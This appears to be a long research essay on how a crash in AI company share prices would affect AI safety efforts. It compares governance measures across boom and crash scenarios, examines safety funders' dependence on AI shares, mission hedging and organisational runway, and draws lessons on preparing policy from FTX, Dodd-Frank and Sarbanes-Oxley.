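Delaying a law to keep options open can mean losing the chance to pass it. A legislature that is ready to pass an audit law this year may not be ready next year, and a government with no staff who understand AI models cannot respond quickly. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, makes keeping options open the basis for governing AI when both too much and too little regulation could be very costly. A government often has to act early to keep its options open, for example by setting up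 a testing centre before it knows what it will need to test.

### How a crash changes the value of each measure

The next table compares how valuable real safety measures would be in a crash and in a continued boom. The entries are inferences from how the measures work, because an AI industry this large has never crashed.

| Measure | Crash with progress | Crash with stall | Easiest time to secure it |
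|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research inside labs | Falls | Falls further | Boom |
| Alignment research outside labs | Rises if donors can still pay | About the same | Boom |
| Outside evaluation | Rises | About the same | Boom |
| Voluntary company commitments | Falls | Falls | Boom |
| Transparency and audit laws | About the same | Falls somewhat | Boom |
| Whistleblower protection | Rises | About the same | Either |
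| Liability | Falls for failing firms | Falls for failing firms | Crash |
| Controls on computing power | Falls | Falls | Boom |
| International agreements | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Campaigns for a pause | Rises | Falls | Crash |

**Alignment research**, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, depends most on where researchers do it. Inside a frontier lab, they can study unreleased models and influence how the company trains new ones. But a company short of money can, at a few weeks' notice, cut research that brings in no revenue. Remmelt thinks the strategy was failing even in the boom, and cites OpenAI's decision to close its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. One closure is weak evidence about other teams and labs, but it shows that ample funding doesn't always protect such teams. One of his readers expected the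 researchers' influence to outlast their employers, because researchers from a bankrupt lab would move to other jobs in the field.

Outside the labs, a crash could make alignment research cheaper. Computing power would cost less, and groups that could still pay salaries would have more applicants with experience. In a stall, findings about current models would stay relevant longer, unless the next advance came from a very different kind of model.

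**Outside evaluation** would become more valuable in a crash with progress, because officials who saw share prices fall would need independent evidence that models were still improving. Whether evaluators could provide it would depend on who funded them. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft Great American AI Act would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Legislators could cut that budget, but a fall in AI share prices would not automatically reduce it. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposed an "industry-backed" body under federal oversight to set standards and verify voluntary audits. If "industry-backed" means funded by the labs, the body's income would shrink in a crash.

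**Voluntary commitments** are useful only while a company chooses to keep them. In a boom, a lab can easily afford extra tests and gains goodwill from them. In a crash, it has to weigh spending on those tests against paying salaries, and a firm that buys a failing lab doesn't have to keep the lab's promises.

**Transparency and audit laws** hold their value better because companies must obey them in good years and bad. They are less useful in a stall, when labs have fewer dangerous new abilities to disclose. They can also weaken without being repealed if a recession shrinks the enforcement agency or a struggling lab's revenue falls below the law's threshold.

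These laws also meet another of RAND's tests of robustness, which is that people with different expectations should find them useful. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brings together two groups with opposite forecasts. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect its effects to spread gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. Both groups support transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI. If a crash moved a legislator from the first view to the second, they would still have reasons to keep an audit law.

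**Whistleblower protection** is cheap and works in every scenario. Its value would probably rise in a crash, because managers under pressure have more reason to skip tests and employees whose shares have lost most of their value have less to lose by speaking up. But those employees would also find it harder to get another job, which makes protection from dismissal more important. California's law SB 53 already protects some employees who report AI risks, though Abra Ganz and Karl Koch argued in Transformer that its protections were not good enough.

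**Liability** gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for the harm it causes. It works poorly against a company close to bankruptcy, which cannot pay more than it has. A crash would therefore weaken the incentive, but it would also make liability laws easier to pass. Leicht expects a fall in share prices to strengthen every group that lost earlier fights over AI, including environmentalists, copyright holders and trade unions, and several of these have reasons to want AI companies to pay damages. Compulsory insurance could preserve some of the incentive if insurers were willing to sell it.

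**Controls on computing power** restrict who may buy advanced chips or require developers to report very large training runs. They work best when chips are scarce and a few rich companies buy most of them. After a crash, bankrupt data centres might sell chips to buyers who are harder to trace, and governments might relax export rules to help their chipmakers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that attempts to stop the spread of AI are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. They would rather spread defences across society.

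Export controls also work only for a limited time. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years under the controls to build its own chip industry. A long stall after a crash would give China that time.

**International agreements** could become easier or harder to reach in a crash. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva security institute GCSP, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. A crash might reduce the pressure to race and give them more time to negotiate. But Chatham House describes a crash in which Western companies retreat to premium customers and government contracts, while cheap Chinese models take over much of the rest of the market. The Chinese government would then have less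 reason to accept limits, and the American government might see them as a concession to a rival that was catching up.

**Campaigns for a pause** in AI development face their strongest opponents in a boom, when labs are rich and whole economies depend on their growth. In a crash with progress, the opponents would be weaker and the reason for a pause would remain. Leicht thinks anti-AI populism would become more attractive to politicians, although he sees that as a threat to careful policy. In a stall, the case is harder to make because the public would see little to pause. A pause could also do harm if AI proved less dangerous than its opponents feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Some scores in a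 real table should therefore be negative, which a scale from 0 to 10 does not allow.

### When to act

The last column of the table matters because the best time to secure a measure is often not when it does the most good. Someone who wants an audit law in force during a crash should try to pass it during the boom. Once it passes, its opponents need a majority to repeal it, which is much harder than blocking a bill. A company's promise offers less protection because the company can withdraw it quickly.

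Other measures become possible only in one scenario. A law strict enough to slow the largest labs might have no chance until those labs are in trouble, and legislators in a hurry can pass it then only if someone has already drafted it. The crisis package scores 1 in a boom and 9 in a crash, but the 9 assumes that the organisation drafted the package during the boom. A group that starts writing only after the crash begins should give its package a much lower score.

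RAND's researchers, drawing on an earlier planning method, divide an adaptive plan into "shaping actions", which try to influence which future occurs, "hedging actions", which limit the damage if a bad future occurs, and "signposts", which show when the plan needs to change. Audit laws are mostly shaping actions, a cash reserve is a hedge, and triggers based on cloud spending or test results are signposts. An organisation with a reserve but no triggers may hold on to its money long after it should have spent it. The RAND book also warns that people sometimes pretend to be adaptive to avoid a hard choice.

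### Where the method can mislead

The scores are guesses, and small changes can reverse the result. If the laws scored 7 in a boom instead of 6, their expected value would rise to 6.4 and they would beat lab work. They would also beat it if lab work scored 7 instead of 8. Few planners could defend a difference of one point, so the expected values are effectively tied at these probabilities. The regret result is less sensitive to the scores. To match the laws on regret, lab work would have to score at least 6 in a crash with progress, twice its present score, and at least 3 in a crash with a stall, three times its present score. A planner should vary every score like this before trusting the ranking.

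Omitting a scenario can distort the comparison more than a bad score can. Suppose AI became powerful enough within two years to decide the outcome, before any new law took effect. If lab work scores 10 in that scenario, the laws 2, the crisis package 0 and the reserve 1, the largest regret is now 8 for the laws and still 6 for lab work, so lab work becomes the minimax choice. This would happen even if the new scenario had a probability of 1%, which is the fault Savage identified.

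The RAND researchers would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one, because analysts can remove an implausible future later. They also cite psychological research finding that people prefer stories with one dramatic event to stories of slow change. A crash is such an event, so planners who worry about it may overlook a five-year decline in which investment shrinks a little every year, no trigger is met, and donors gradually lose interest.

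Measures also affect one another, but the table scores each one alone. A group that publicly campaigns for strict laws may lose the access to labs that its researchers need. Voluntary commitments can help companies argue that laws are unnecessary. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, makes an audit law more effective, because employees can tell auditors where to look. If two measures interact strongly, the planner should score the pair in a separate row.

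Splitting a budget across several measures to hedge against uncertainty can be worse than choosing any single one. If half a budget buys half the effect, an organisation that splits its money between lab work and the laws scores 7, 4.5 and 2 in the three scenarios. Its expected value is 6.0 and its largest regret is 4.5, which is a reasonable compromise. But half a campaign may pass no law. The scores are then 4, 1.5 and 0.5, the expected value drops to about 3.2, and the largest regret rises to 7.5. The AI safety field as a whole can hedge more easily than its members can, because one group can specialise in lab work and another in legislation while funders monitor the overall balance.

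### The case for not hedging

Some people think preparing for a crash is a mistake because the most important decisions about AI will come within a few years. If they are right, money saved for 2030 may be spent too late to help, and a plan that works reasonably well in every scenario may be inadequate in the one that matters most.

In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the policies he had supported so far "no regret" actions (Clark 2025, *Import AI 405*). He thought these policies, which included outside testing of models, better monitoring of the economy and stronger security at the labs, would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, but would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He then considered measures that planners would regret if AI took longer. Extreme security would slow labs down and make their employees miserable, and mandatory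 tests by outsiders would add friction and might provoke a backlash. Dramatic public warnings could make officials less willing to listen the next time.

RAND's researchers acknowledge that robustness does not suit everyone. People who define failure as missing a "fleeting chance" may care most about the few scenarios in which they can achieve a great deal. The researchers had entrepreneurs and aggrieved political leaders in mind, but the description also fits someone who believes the next three years will decide whether humanity keeps control of AI.

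The fullest argument for planning around early dates came from a reader of Ord's essay, who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On such a short timescale, fewer people would be working on the problem, so each would matter more. They could also aim their work at companies and techniques that already exist. Work designed for an early date usually remains useful if automation comes later, while work designed for a later date is less often useful if automation comes early. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes early dates more plausible than they were when Ord wrote in March 2026.

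Suppose success in a boom matters three times as much as success in either kind of crash, because a boom is when AI will become decisive. In the example, the laws would then beat lab work only if the probability of a boom were below about 31%, instead of 57%. That change would be large enough to justify ignoring the crash scenarios for most plausible estimates.

But the weighting assumes that a crash would postpone the decisive period. If models kept improving, a crash with progress might matter as much as a boom. Giving both scenarios triple weight moves the threshold only from 57% to 53%. So the argument against hedging is a strong reason not to prepare for a stall, but a much weaker reason not to prepare for a crash with progress. Someone who expects decisive AI by 2029 still has reason to ask whether a plan would work if half the safety budget disappeared in 2027.

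Ord accepts that people should hedge against transformative AI arriving early, but thinks AI safety workers may be betting on it instead. He gives it a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for the risk that transformative AI arrives first.

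Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, questions whether early scenarios offer the most influence. It estimates how much good someone could do if each scenario occurred, leaving aside how likely each one is, and finds that the answer depends on what the person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once can probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover if fully automated AI research arrives by the end of 2027. Large donors can probably do more if it arrives around 2035, because there are few ways to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Forethought's 2035 scenario allows for a brief AI winter before then. On this reasoning, the foundation that funds the rest of the field has good reason to prepare for a crash, while an engineer who already works on a lab's safety team has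 little reason to do so.

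## Protecting the funding of safety work

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who invested early in AI companies. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Other investors in the round included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. Funders tied to these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for more than three-quarters of what known funders expect to give in 2026.

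| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | Main source of money | Link to AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Meta shares, though fewer than before; early investment in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | Donors it advises | Varies by donor |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI | Almost total |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Its own investments | Early investment in Anthropic |
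| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn | Early investment in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Google fortune; early investment in Anthropic |

The amount of AI stock behind a funder is a poor guide to how much its giving would fall in a crash. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% in the company was worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation's expected safety grants for 2026 are about 0.2% of that. It could lose half its wealth and keep giving the same amount, as long as it could turn some of its stake into cash.

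Coefficient Giving spends a much larger share of its donors' wealth. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would use up their fortune. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The money is still exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price unless the non-profit has since sold the stake.

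Coefficient has also been recruiting other donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, over $200 million of it from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. The new donors make Coefficient's funding safer only if their wealth comes from different sources than Tuna and Moskovitz's, and many of the richest potential donors to AI safety are Anthropic employees.

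### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three large pools of charitable money that Anthropic's listing created, all in the company's own shares. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026, holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated these pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares.

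The table values each pool at the listing price of $83, at half that price, and at one and a half times that price.

| | $41.50 a share | $83 a share | $124.50 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $35 billion | $70 billion | $148 billion |
| Staff pledges and matching gifts | $33 billion | $66 billion | $100 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $56 billion | $112 billion | $168 billion |

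Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50%. The fund more than doubles in the last column because that figure is based on the board doing so.

The value of the founders' pledge has already changed a lot. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October it was worth $79 billion at the latest private price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Three weeks later it was worth $112 billion at the listing price. The founders can also withdraw the pledge, since the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

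None of these donors can sell much yet. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days from 18 November 2026, or until 17 May 2027, though the restriction may end sooner, after the company reports first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. A crash before May would therefore hit donors before they had a chance to diversify. Even once donors can sell, the money may reach charities slowly, because many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which provide an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

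It is also unclear how much of this money AI safety groups will receive. The founders have not chosen recipients, and Anthropic has said that its fund might support non-profits or directly pay groups of people, including workers affected by AI. A safety organisation that budgets for a share of the $112 billion is relying on the share price, the founders' intentions and their choice of cause.

### What happened after FTX

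Safety organisations have lost a major donor before. In mid-2022 Forbes estimated the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, at $24 billion. This was nearly half of the money then available to causes favoured by effective altruists, which *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* put at close to $50 billion at its peak. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September (Fortune 2022), two months before FTX collapsed in November.

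The New York Times found that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic had received $500 million of that as an investment, so the others shared roughly $30 million. The sums were small by today's standards, but some grantees had already hired staff or made plans based on them. Some never received the money. Others risked having to return money they had already spent, because a bankrupt company's creditors can demand back payments it made before it failed. ProPublica, a news organisation, had a grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation that was to be paid in instalments, and the foundation put the April 2023 and April 2024 payments on hold.

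The other big funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lost about half of its available assets during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. It helped some of FTX's grantees, but in November it paused most new commitments in AI safety, pandemic prevention and related fields while it worked out what it could afford. It continued to honour its existing commitments.

The pause lasted only a month or two, but the standard for new grants rose sharply. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that staff had ranked nearly every grant from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and set a new minimum for funding. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own spending in those fields would have qualified outright, and another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate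 of the share that would have qualified was 55%. He still expected total spending to stay level or rise, because many good projects had lost their other funders. A group could therefore lose its grant even though its main funder was spending as much as before.

Unlike in FTX's collapse, grants that a solvent donor had already paid would be safe in an AI crash, since there would be no fraud or bankruptcy to give anyone grounds to reclaim them. But replacement funding would be harder to find, because most potential funders would have lost money in the same week for the same reason. FTX's grantees could turn to a funder whose wealth, though badly reduced, came from a different industry.

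### Why a donor's pace matters

Karnofsky also gave figures that help predict how donors will react. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor who spends 8% of the starting sum each year will run out in about 20 years.

A foundation with $10 billion might spend $800 million a year under this plan. If its assets halve, it must cut spending to $400 million a year to last another 20 years. If it keeps spending $800 million, it will run out in a little under eight years. A donor who believes that the next eight years will decide how AI turns out may see no reason to cut. This is one way that expecting powerful AI soon protects safety organisations.

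This protection is limited for a foundation that already plans to spend everything in eight years, because it would have only about three and a half years of money left if its assets halved. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, has been moving toward faster spending. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that it supports, listed the growth in the foundation's assets and its wish to spend them faster among the reasons for the foundation's renewed commitment of $175 million, which is roughly in line with its past support.

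### Mission hedging

Some donors keep AI shares on purpose. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran explained the reasoning in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), a paper on how foundations should invest their endowments. A foundation that fights an industry's harm needs the most money when that harm is greatest. If the industry's shares also do well at such times, the foundation can help more by holding extra shares than by selling them. Roth Tran called this mission hedging. Hauke Hillebrandt had brought the idea to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, when her paper was still a draft.

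Applied to AI, the argument is that rapid progress raises both the danger and the value of the donor's shares. If progress disappoints, the donor has less money to give, but the danger is also smaller.

An example shows when this works. Suppose a boom has a 60% chance and a crash 40%. An AI-heavy portfolio doubles in a boom and shrinks to 0.4 of its value in a crash. A balanced portfolio grows to 1.3 times its value in a boom and shrinks to 0.9 in a crash. Let v be the good that a dollar does after a crash, compared with a dollar in a boom. For every dollar invested, the expected good is:

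AI-heavy: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × v = 1.2 + 0.16v

Balanced: 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 × v = 0.78 + 0.36v

The balanced portfolio is better when 0.2v is more than 0.42, or v is above 2.1. If a dollar does equal good in a boom and a crash (v = 1), the AI-heavy portfolio does better, at 1.36 against 1.14. The threshold for v rises with the chance of a boom, from 1.4 at 50% to 5.6 at 80%.

So the choice depends on whether a crash is the best time for the work the donor wants to fund. The invented scores in the earlier comparison of safety measures give rough values of v. If a crash is twice as likely to leave progress intact as to involve a stall, work inside labs scores an average of 2.3 after a crash and 8 in a boom, which makes v about 0.3. It is about 0.8 for audit and reporting laws and about 7 for a package of strict laws held ready for a crisis. On these scores, a donor who pays for researchers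 inside labs does better to keep the AI shares, while one who expects to pay for a campaign to regulate a weakened industry does better to sell them before a crash.

A donor's best portfolio also depends on what other donors hold. If every safety donor holds the AI-heavy portfolio, the field has five times as much money in a boom as in a crash. Each extra dollar probably does less good in the boom, because other donors have already paid for the best projects. If the good done by a dollar is inversely proportional to the total available, a dollar does five times as much good after a crash as in a boom, before allowing for the greater importance of the problem in a boom. A small donor in such a field should choose the balanced portfolio unless a boom makes the work at least 2.4 times as important (5 divided by 2.1).

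Mission hedging also assumes that the shares will fall only when the danger does. That is roughly true in a technical stall. But in a financial crash with continued technical progress, which was the more likely of the two on the evidence of late 2026, the donor loses the money while the models keep improving.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Several of Todd's readers objected to safety donors owning AI shares at all. One compared it to climate donors investing in oil companies, but worried more about bias than hypocrisy. A donor who stands to gain from another rise in Anthropic's price might decide that a pause in AI development is impossible, or that there are many years left to act, without noticing how convenient those conclusions are. Another reader thought most people would find it bizarre to warn that a company might end humanity while living off its success.

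Someone suggested holding the shares through a donor-advised fund or a private foundation, so that the donor could not profit personally. Tuna and Moskovitz have done something similar. A reader replied that the donor would still be biased, because few people who give to charity would turn down the chance to give away a billion dollars. That seems right, since the donor's plans for doing good would still depend on the company's success.

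Todd shared the worry about bias and credibility but thought selling AI shares would cost too much. He imagined that transformative AI raised AI companies from 5% of the stock market to 50%, so that their shares grew ten times as much as the market as a whole. A donor who held the whole market would then have given up 90% of the possible gain, and one who held no AI shares about 95%. Todd said he felt uneasy about the conflict of interest but did not think it was bad enough to justify giving up that much.

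His calculation depends heavily on the 5%. One of his readers pointed out that a few big technology companies with large AI businesses already made up around 30% of the S&P 500. If AI companies started at 30% of the market and reached 50%, their shares would beat the market by a factor of only 1.7, or 3.3 if they became the entire market. Selling AI shares to buy an index fund would then cost far less than Todd supposed, although a donor who picked the few biggest winners could still do much better.

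Todd also argued that selling AI shares would not solve the funding problem, because other investments, especially cryptocurrency, would probably fall at the same time. This is a good reason to hold cash or government bonds as well as other shares, but a weaker reason to keep AI shares, which would probably fall further than the rest.

### Assets that gain when AI shares fall

A different reader argued for the opposite of mission hedging. A donor who is very pessimistic about making advanced AI safe might think that humanity's best hope is a crash followed by slower progress. That donor should own assets that rise when AI shares fall, so that they have money to spend when it could do the most good.

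Suppose one of these assets becomes worthless in a boom and grows to 2.2 times its value in a crash. A donor could put 65% of a portfolio into the AI-heavy investments from the example and 35% into this asset. In a boom, the portfolio would end at 1.3 times its original value, the same as the balanced portfolio. In a crash, it would end at 1.03 times, compared with 0.9 for the balanced portfolio. The advantage disappears if the asset grows to less than about 1.8 times its value in a crash, which might well happen because people pay extra for insurance.

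Todd listed less extreme choices that might offset the losses from a crash without giving up the gains from a boom. They included shares in electricity and mining companies, land, bets against long-term government bonds, and funds that follow market trends. He found drawbacks in all of them. Electricity and mining shares, for example, could do well when inflation hurts AI companies, but would fall with the rest of the market in a recession. Donors would also have to invest billions of dollars in these assets to change the field's overall financial position.

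Betting against AI companies also creates a conflict of interest. A donor who profits when a lab fails has a reason to exaggerate the lab's dangers, and journalists would quickly point that out. A safety organisation that publishes research on AI companies would do better to hold cash.

### How long reserves last

Most safety organisations have no investments to speak of and need to know how long they could keep going. An organisation's runway after a fall in income depends on the gap between what it spends and what it still receives:

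Months of runway = 12 × R / (S − I × (1 − a × d))

R is an organization's reserves, S its yearly spending and I its yearly income before the crash. The letter a is the share of that income that comes from donors with wealth in AI, and d is the fraction of those donors' contributions that the organization loses.

Suppose an organisation receives and spends $4 million a year, holds $2 million in reserve and gets 70% of its income from such donors. If those donors halve their giving, it loses $1.4 million a year, and its reserves can cover that gap for about 17 months. Dividing reserves by total spending gives six months, which is correct only if all income stops.

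| What happens | Yearly gap | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed income halves | $1.4 million | 17 months |
| AI-exposed income stops | $2.8 million | 9 months |
| It halves after spending has grown to $5 million | $2.4 million | 10 months |
| It halves, and spending falls 20% at once | $0.6 million | 40 months |
| It halves, and spending falls 20% after a year | $1.4 million, then $0.6 million | 24 months |

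Expanding in anticipation of new donations is nearly as dangerous as losing the donors exposed to an AI crash, and many safety groups are now expanding. An organisation that waits a year to cut its spending also loses 16 months of runway compared with making the same cut immediately.

The 17-month estimate is somewhat optimistic. Staff who leave need notice pay, and an office lease may run for years. If the organisation must keep $400,000 for such costs, its remaining money will last under 14 months. A general recession might also reduce the other 30% of its income.

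### Reducing the risk

An organisation can begin by asking its main donors how much of their wealth is in AI shares, when they will be able to sell, and whether they would give the same amount if those shares halved in value. Many donors will not have thought about the last question. If someone at Anthropic has pledged shares but cannot transfer them until May 2027, the organisation should not include that money in its budget for early 2027. A group supported by Coefficient and two smaller funders may also find that all three depend on the same company. Pollard quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

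Grants for several years help most when the money arrives early. Suppose a donor offers $6 million in three equal yearly payments. The organisation thinks there is a 40% chance of a crash after the first payment, and a 50% chance that the donor would then fail to pay the rest. It therefore has a 20% chance of losing $4 million, an expected loss of $800,000, so it should accept as little as $5.2 million if paid in full at the start. Donors may hesitate, because yearly payments let them stop funding a project that goes badly. As a compromise, they could pay most of the money at the start and hold back the rest until the organisation meets agreed goals.

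Organisations should keep their reserves in cash or short-term government bonds, and sell donated shares when they arrive. In the example, two years of runway would take $2.8 million, which is $800,000 more than the organisation has. But saving means spending later, and Coefficient Giving argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and grow. Holding a full year's spending would be hard to justify to a donor who thinks the next two years are decisive. Another $800,000 would be much easier to justify, and the organisation could ask for it as a separate grant.

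The last step is to decide in advance what to cut. The method Open Philanthropy used to rank grants in 2022 also suits a small group. Its staff sometimes split a grant into parts, since the first million dollars for a project usually achieves more than the second. An organisation can likewise divide its own work into parts, list them in order of value, and mark the 20% it would drop first. It can then set a financial trigger for making cuts from the list, so that nobody has to argue about whose project matters most when donations stop.

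Donors can do more than any of their grantees to reduce the risk. As soon as the restrictions on selling end, a donor who plans to support a group for three years could sell enough shares to cover all three years and keep the money in cash. The donor would give up possible gains on those shares, but could still hold the rest of the fortune in AI shares.

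## Preparing policy proposals before a crisis

A safety organisation that keeps its funding through a crash still needs policy proposals prepared in advance. When a crisis makes legislators willing to act, they usually choose among existing proposals because they rarely have time to write new ones.

### How policy windows open

The standard account of this process comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government to explain why some ideas in health and transport received serious attention from government and others did not. Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, a disaster or a worrying statistic convinces officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists write and revise proposals for years,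 whether or not anyone in power is interested. In the political stream, elections, the public mood and pressure groups change what politicians will support. A policy window opens briefly when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass.

Policy windows close when officials think they have dealt with the problem, when they fail to agree and move on, when the event drops out of the news, or when the people in office change. They also close because nobody has a workable proposal, and this is the only cause advocates can do much about.

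Kingdon found that solutions often come before the problems they end up solving. Supporters of urban mass transit, for instance, promoted it as a solution to traffic jams, then pollution, then energy shortages. A weakness of his account is that it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because people often recognise a window for policy change only because a law passed.

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives alive until politicians needed them. Friedman had argued for floating exchange rates since 1953, and the large economies adopted them in 1973, after the system of fixed rates broke down.

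### How Warren's proposal became law

In summer 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, published *Unsafe at Any Rate* in the journal *Democracy*. She observed that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames but could take out a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of costing them their home. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other loans, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission had regulated household goods since the 1970s.

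At that point she had a diagnosis, a memorable comparison and an existing agency to copy, but no bill, budget or sponsor. Those came after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In November, Senate leaders put Warren on the panel overseeing the bank rescue, which gave her a public platform. Senator Richard Durbin and colleagues introduced a bill to create the commission in March 2009. The Obama administration included a version of the commission in its reform plan that June, and about 200 consumer, labour and civil rights groups formed a coalition to fight for the reforms. In July 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

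Congress changed the proposal a good deal on the way.

| | Warren's article, 2007 | Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A separate commission | A bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, with a single director |
| Money | Left open | Up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating costs, outside the yearly budget |
| Reach | Mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans | Most consumer finance, but not most car dealers; existing regulators examine banks with up to $10 billion in assets |
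| Check on its rules | None | A council of regulators can veto a rule by a two-thirds vote |

The administration had also wanted the agency to have the power to make lenders offer simple, standard products. Barney Frank, who led the bill through the House, dropped that power in September 2009 to win votes.

The bureau proved less independent than its founders intended. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. In 2025 the Trump administration halted much of the bureau's work, and Congress cut its maximum funding by almost half. PERI's *No More Bailouts* argues that Wall Street lobbying had already left the wider Dodd–Frank Act full of loopholes.

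Warren's success was also unusual. QOSHE's *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, a repost of a TIME opinion piece, says that policymakers in 2008 had few "off the shelf" ideas and that this led to months of inaction. Other proposals were probably ready but never adopted, so one famous case is poor evidence of how often preparation works.

Congress passed a bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman's failure, but took 22 months to pass the reforms. Advocates preparing for an AI crash therefore need a short set of conditions to attach to an emergency rescue, and a longer bill for the debate that follows.

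### The dispute over whether a crash would help

Remmelt thinks the period after an AI crash would be the best opportunity for enforceable limits, unless an AI system caused a catastrophe or nearly caused one. He would use it to seek limits on computing power, restrictions on scraping data, protection for workers, and product liability. Todd expects politicians to lose interest, while Leicht fears that populist rules would crowd out careful ones.

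Remmelt and Leicht agree on more than it seems. Remmelt accepts that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. Leicht says much the same about catastrophic risks, and adds that safety policy has no natural base on the left or the right, because many on the right dislike regulation and many on the left don't believe that AI is advancing so fast. Both expect a broad, angry coalition that cares little about AGI.

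Remmelt and Leicht disagree about whether that coalition's laws would do any good. Remmelt thinks a limit on computing power or data slows every lab, whatever its supporters' motives. Leicht cares more about the design of the rules. He thinks policy focused on AI products misses some of the worst dangers, such as models that labs use internally, which a ban on certain chatbots would not address.

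Todd's disagreement with them is about the facts. He expects less political energy, rather than energy directed at other targets.

When internet shares crashed in 2000, falling prices alone did not produce a major law. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that the Nasdaq index lost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in December 2001, but a strong reform bill was still stuck in the Senate the following June, when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating billions of dollars. Five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress had passed almost unanimously to regulate company accounts and auditors.

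Rules for internet products fared worse. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000, two months after the peak, but a new chairman dropped the request in 2001. Ramzanali, drawing on a history by Matthew Crain, argues that the bubble helped spread advertising based on tracking users.

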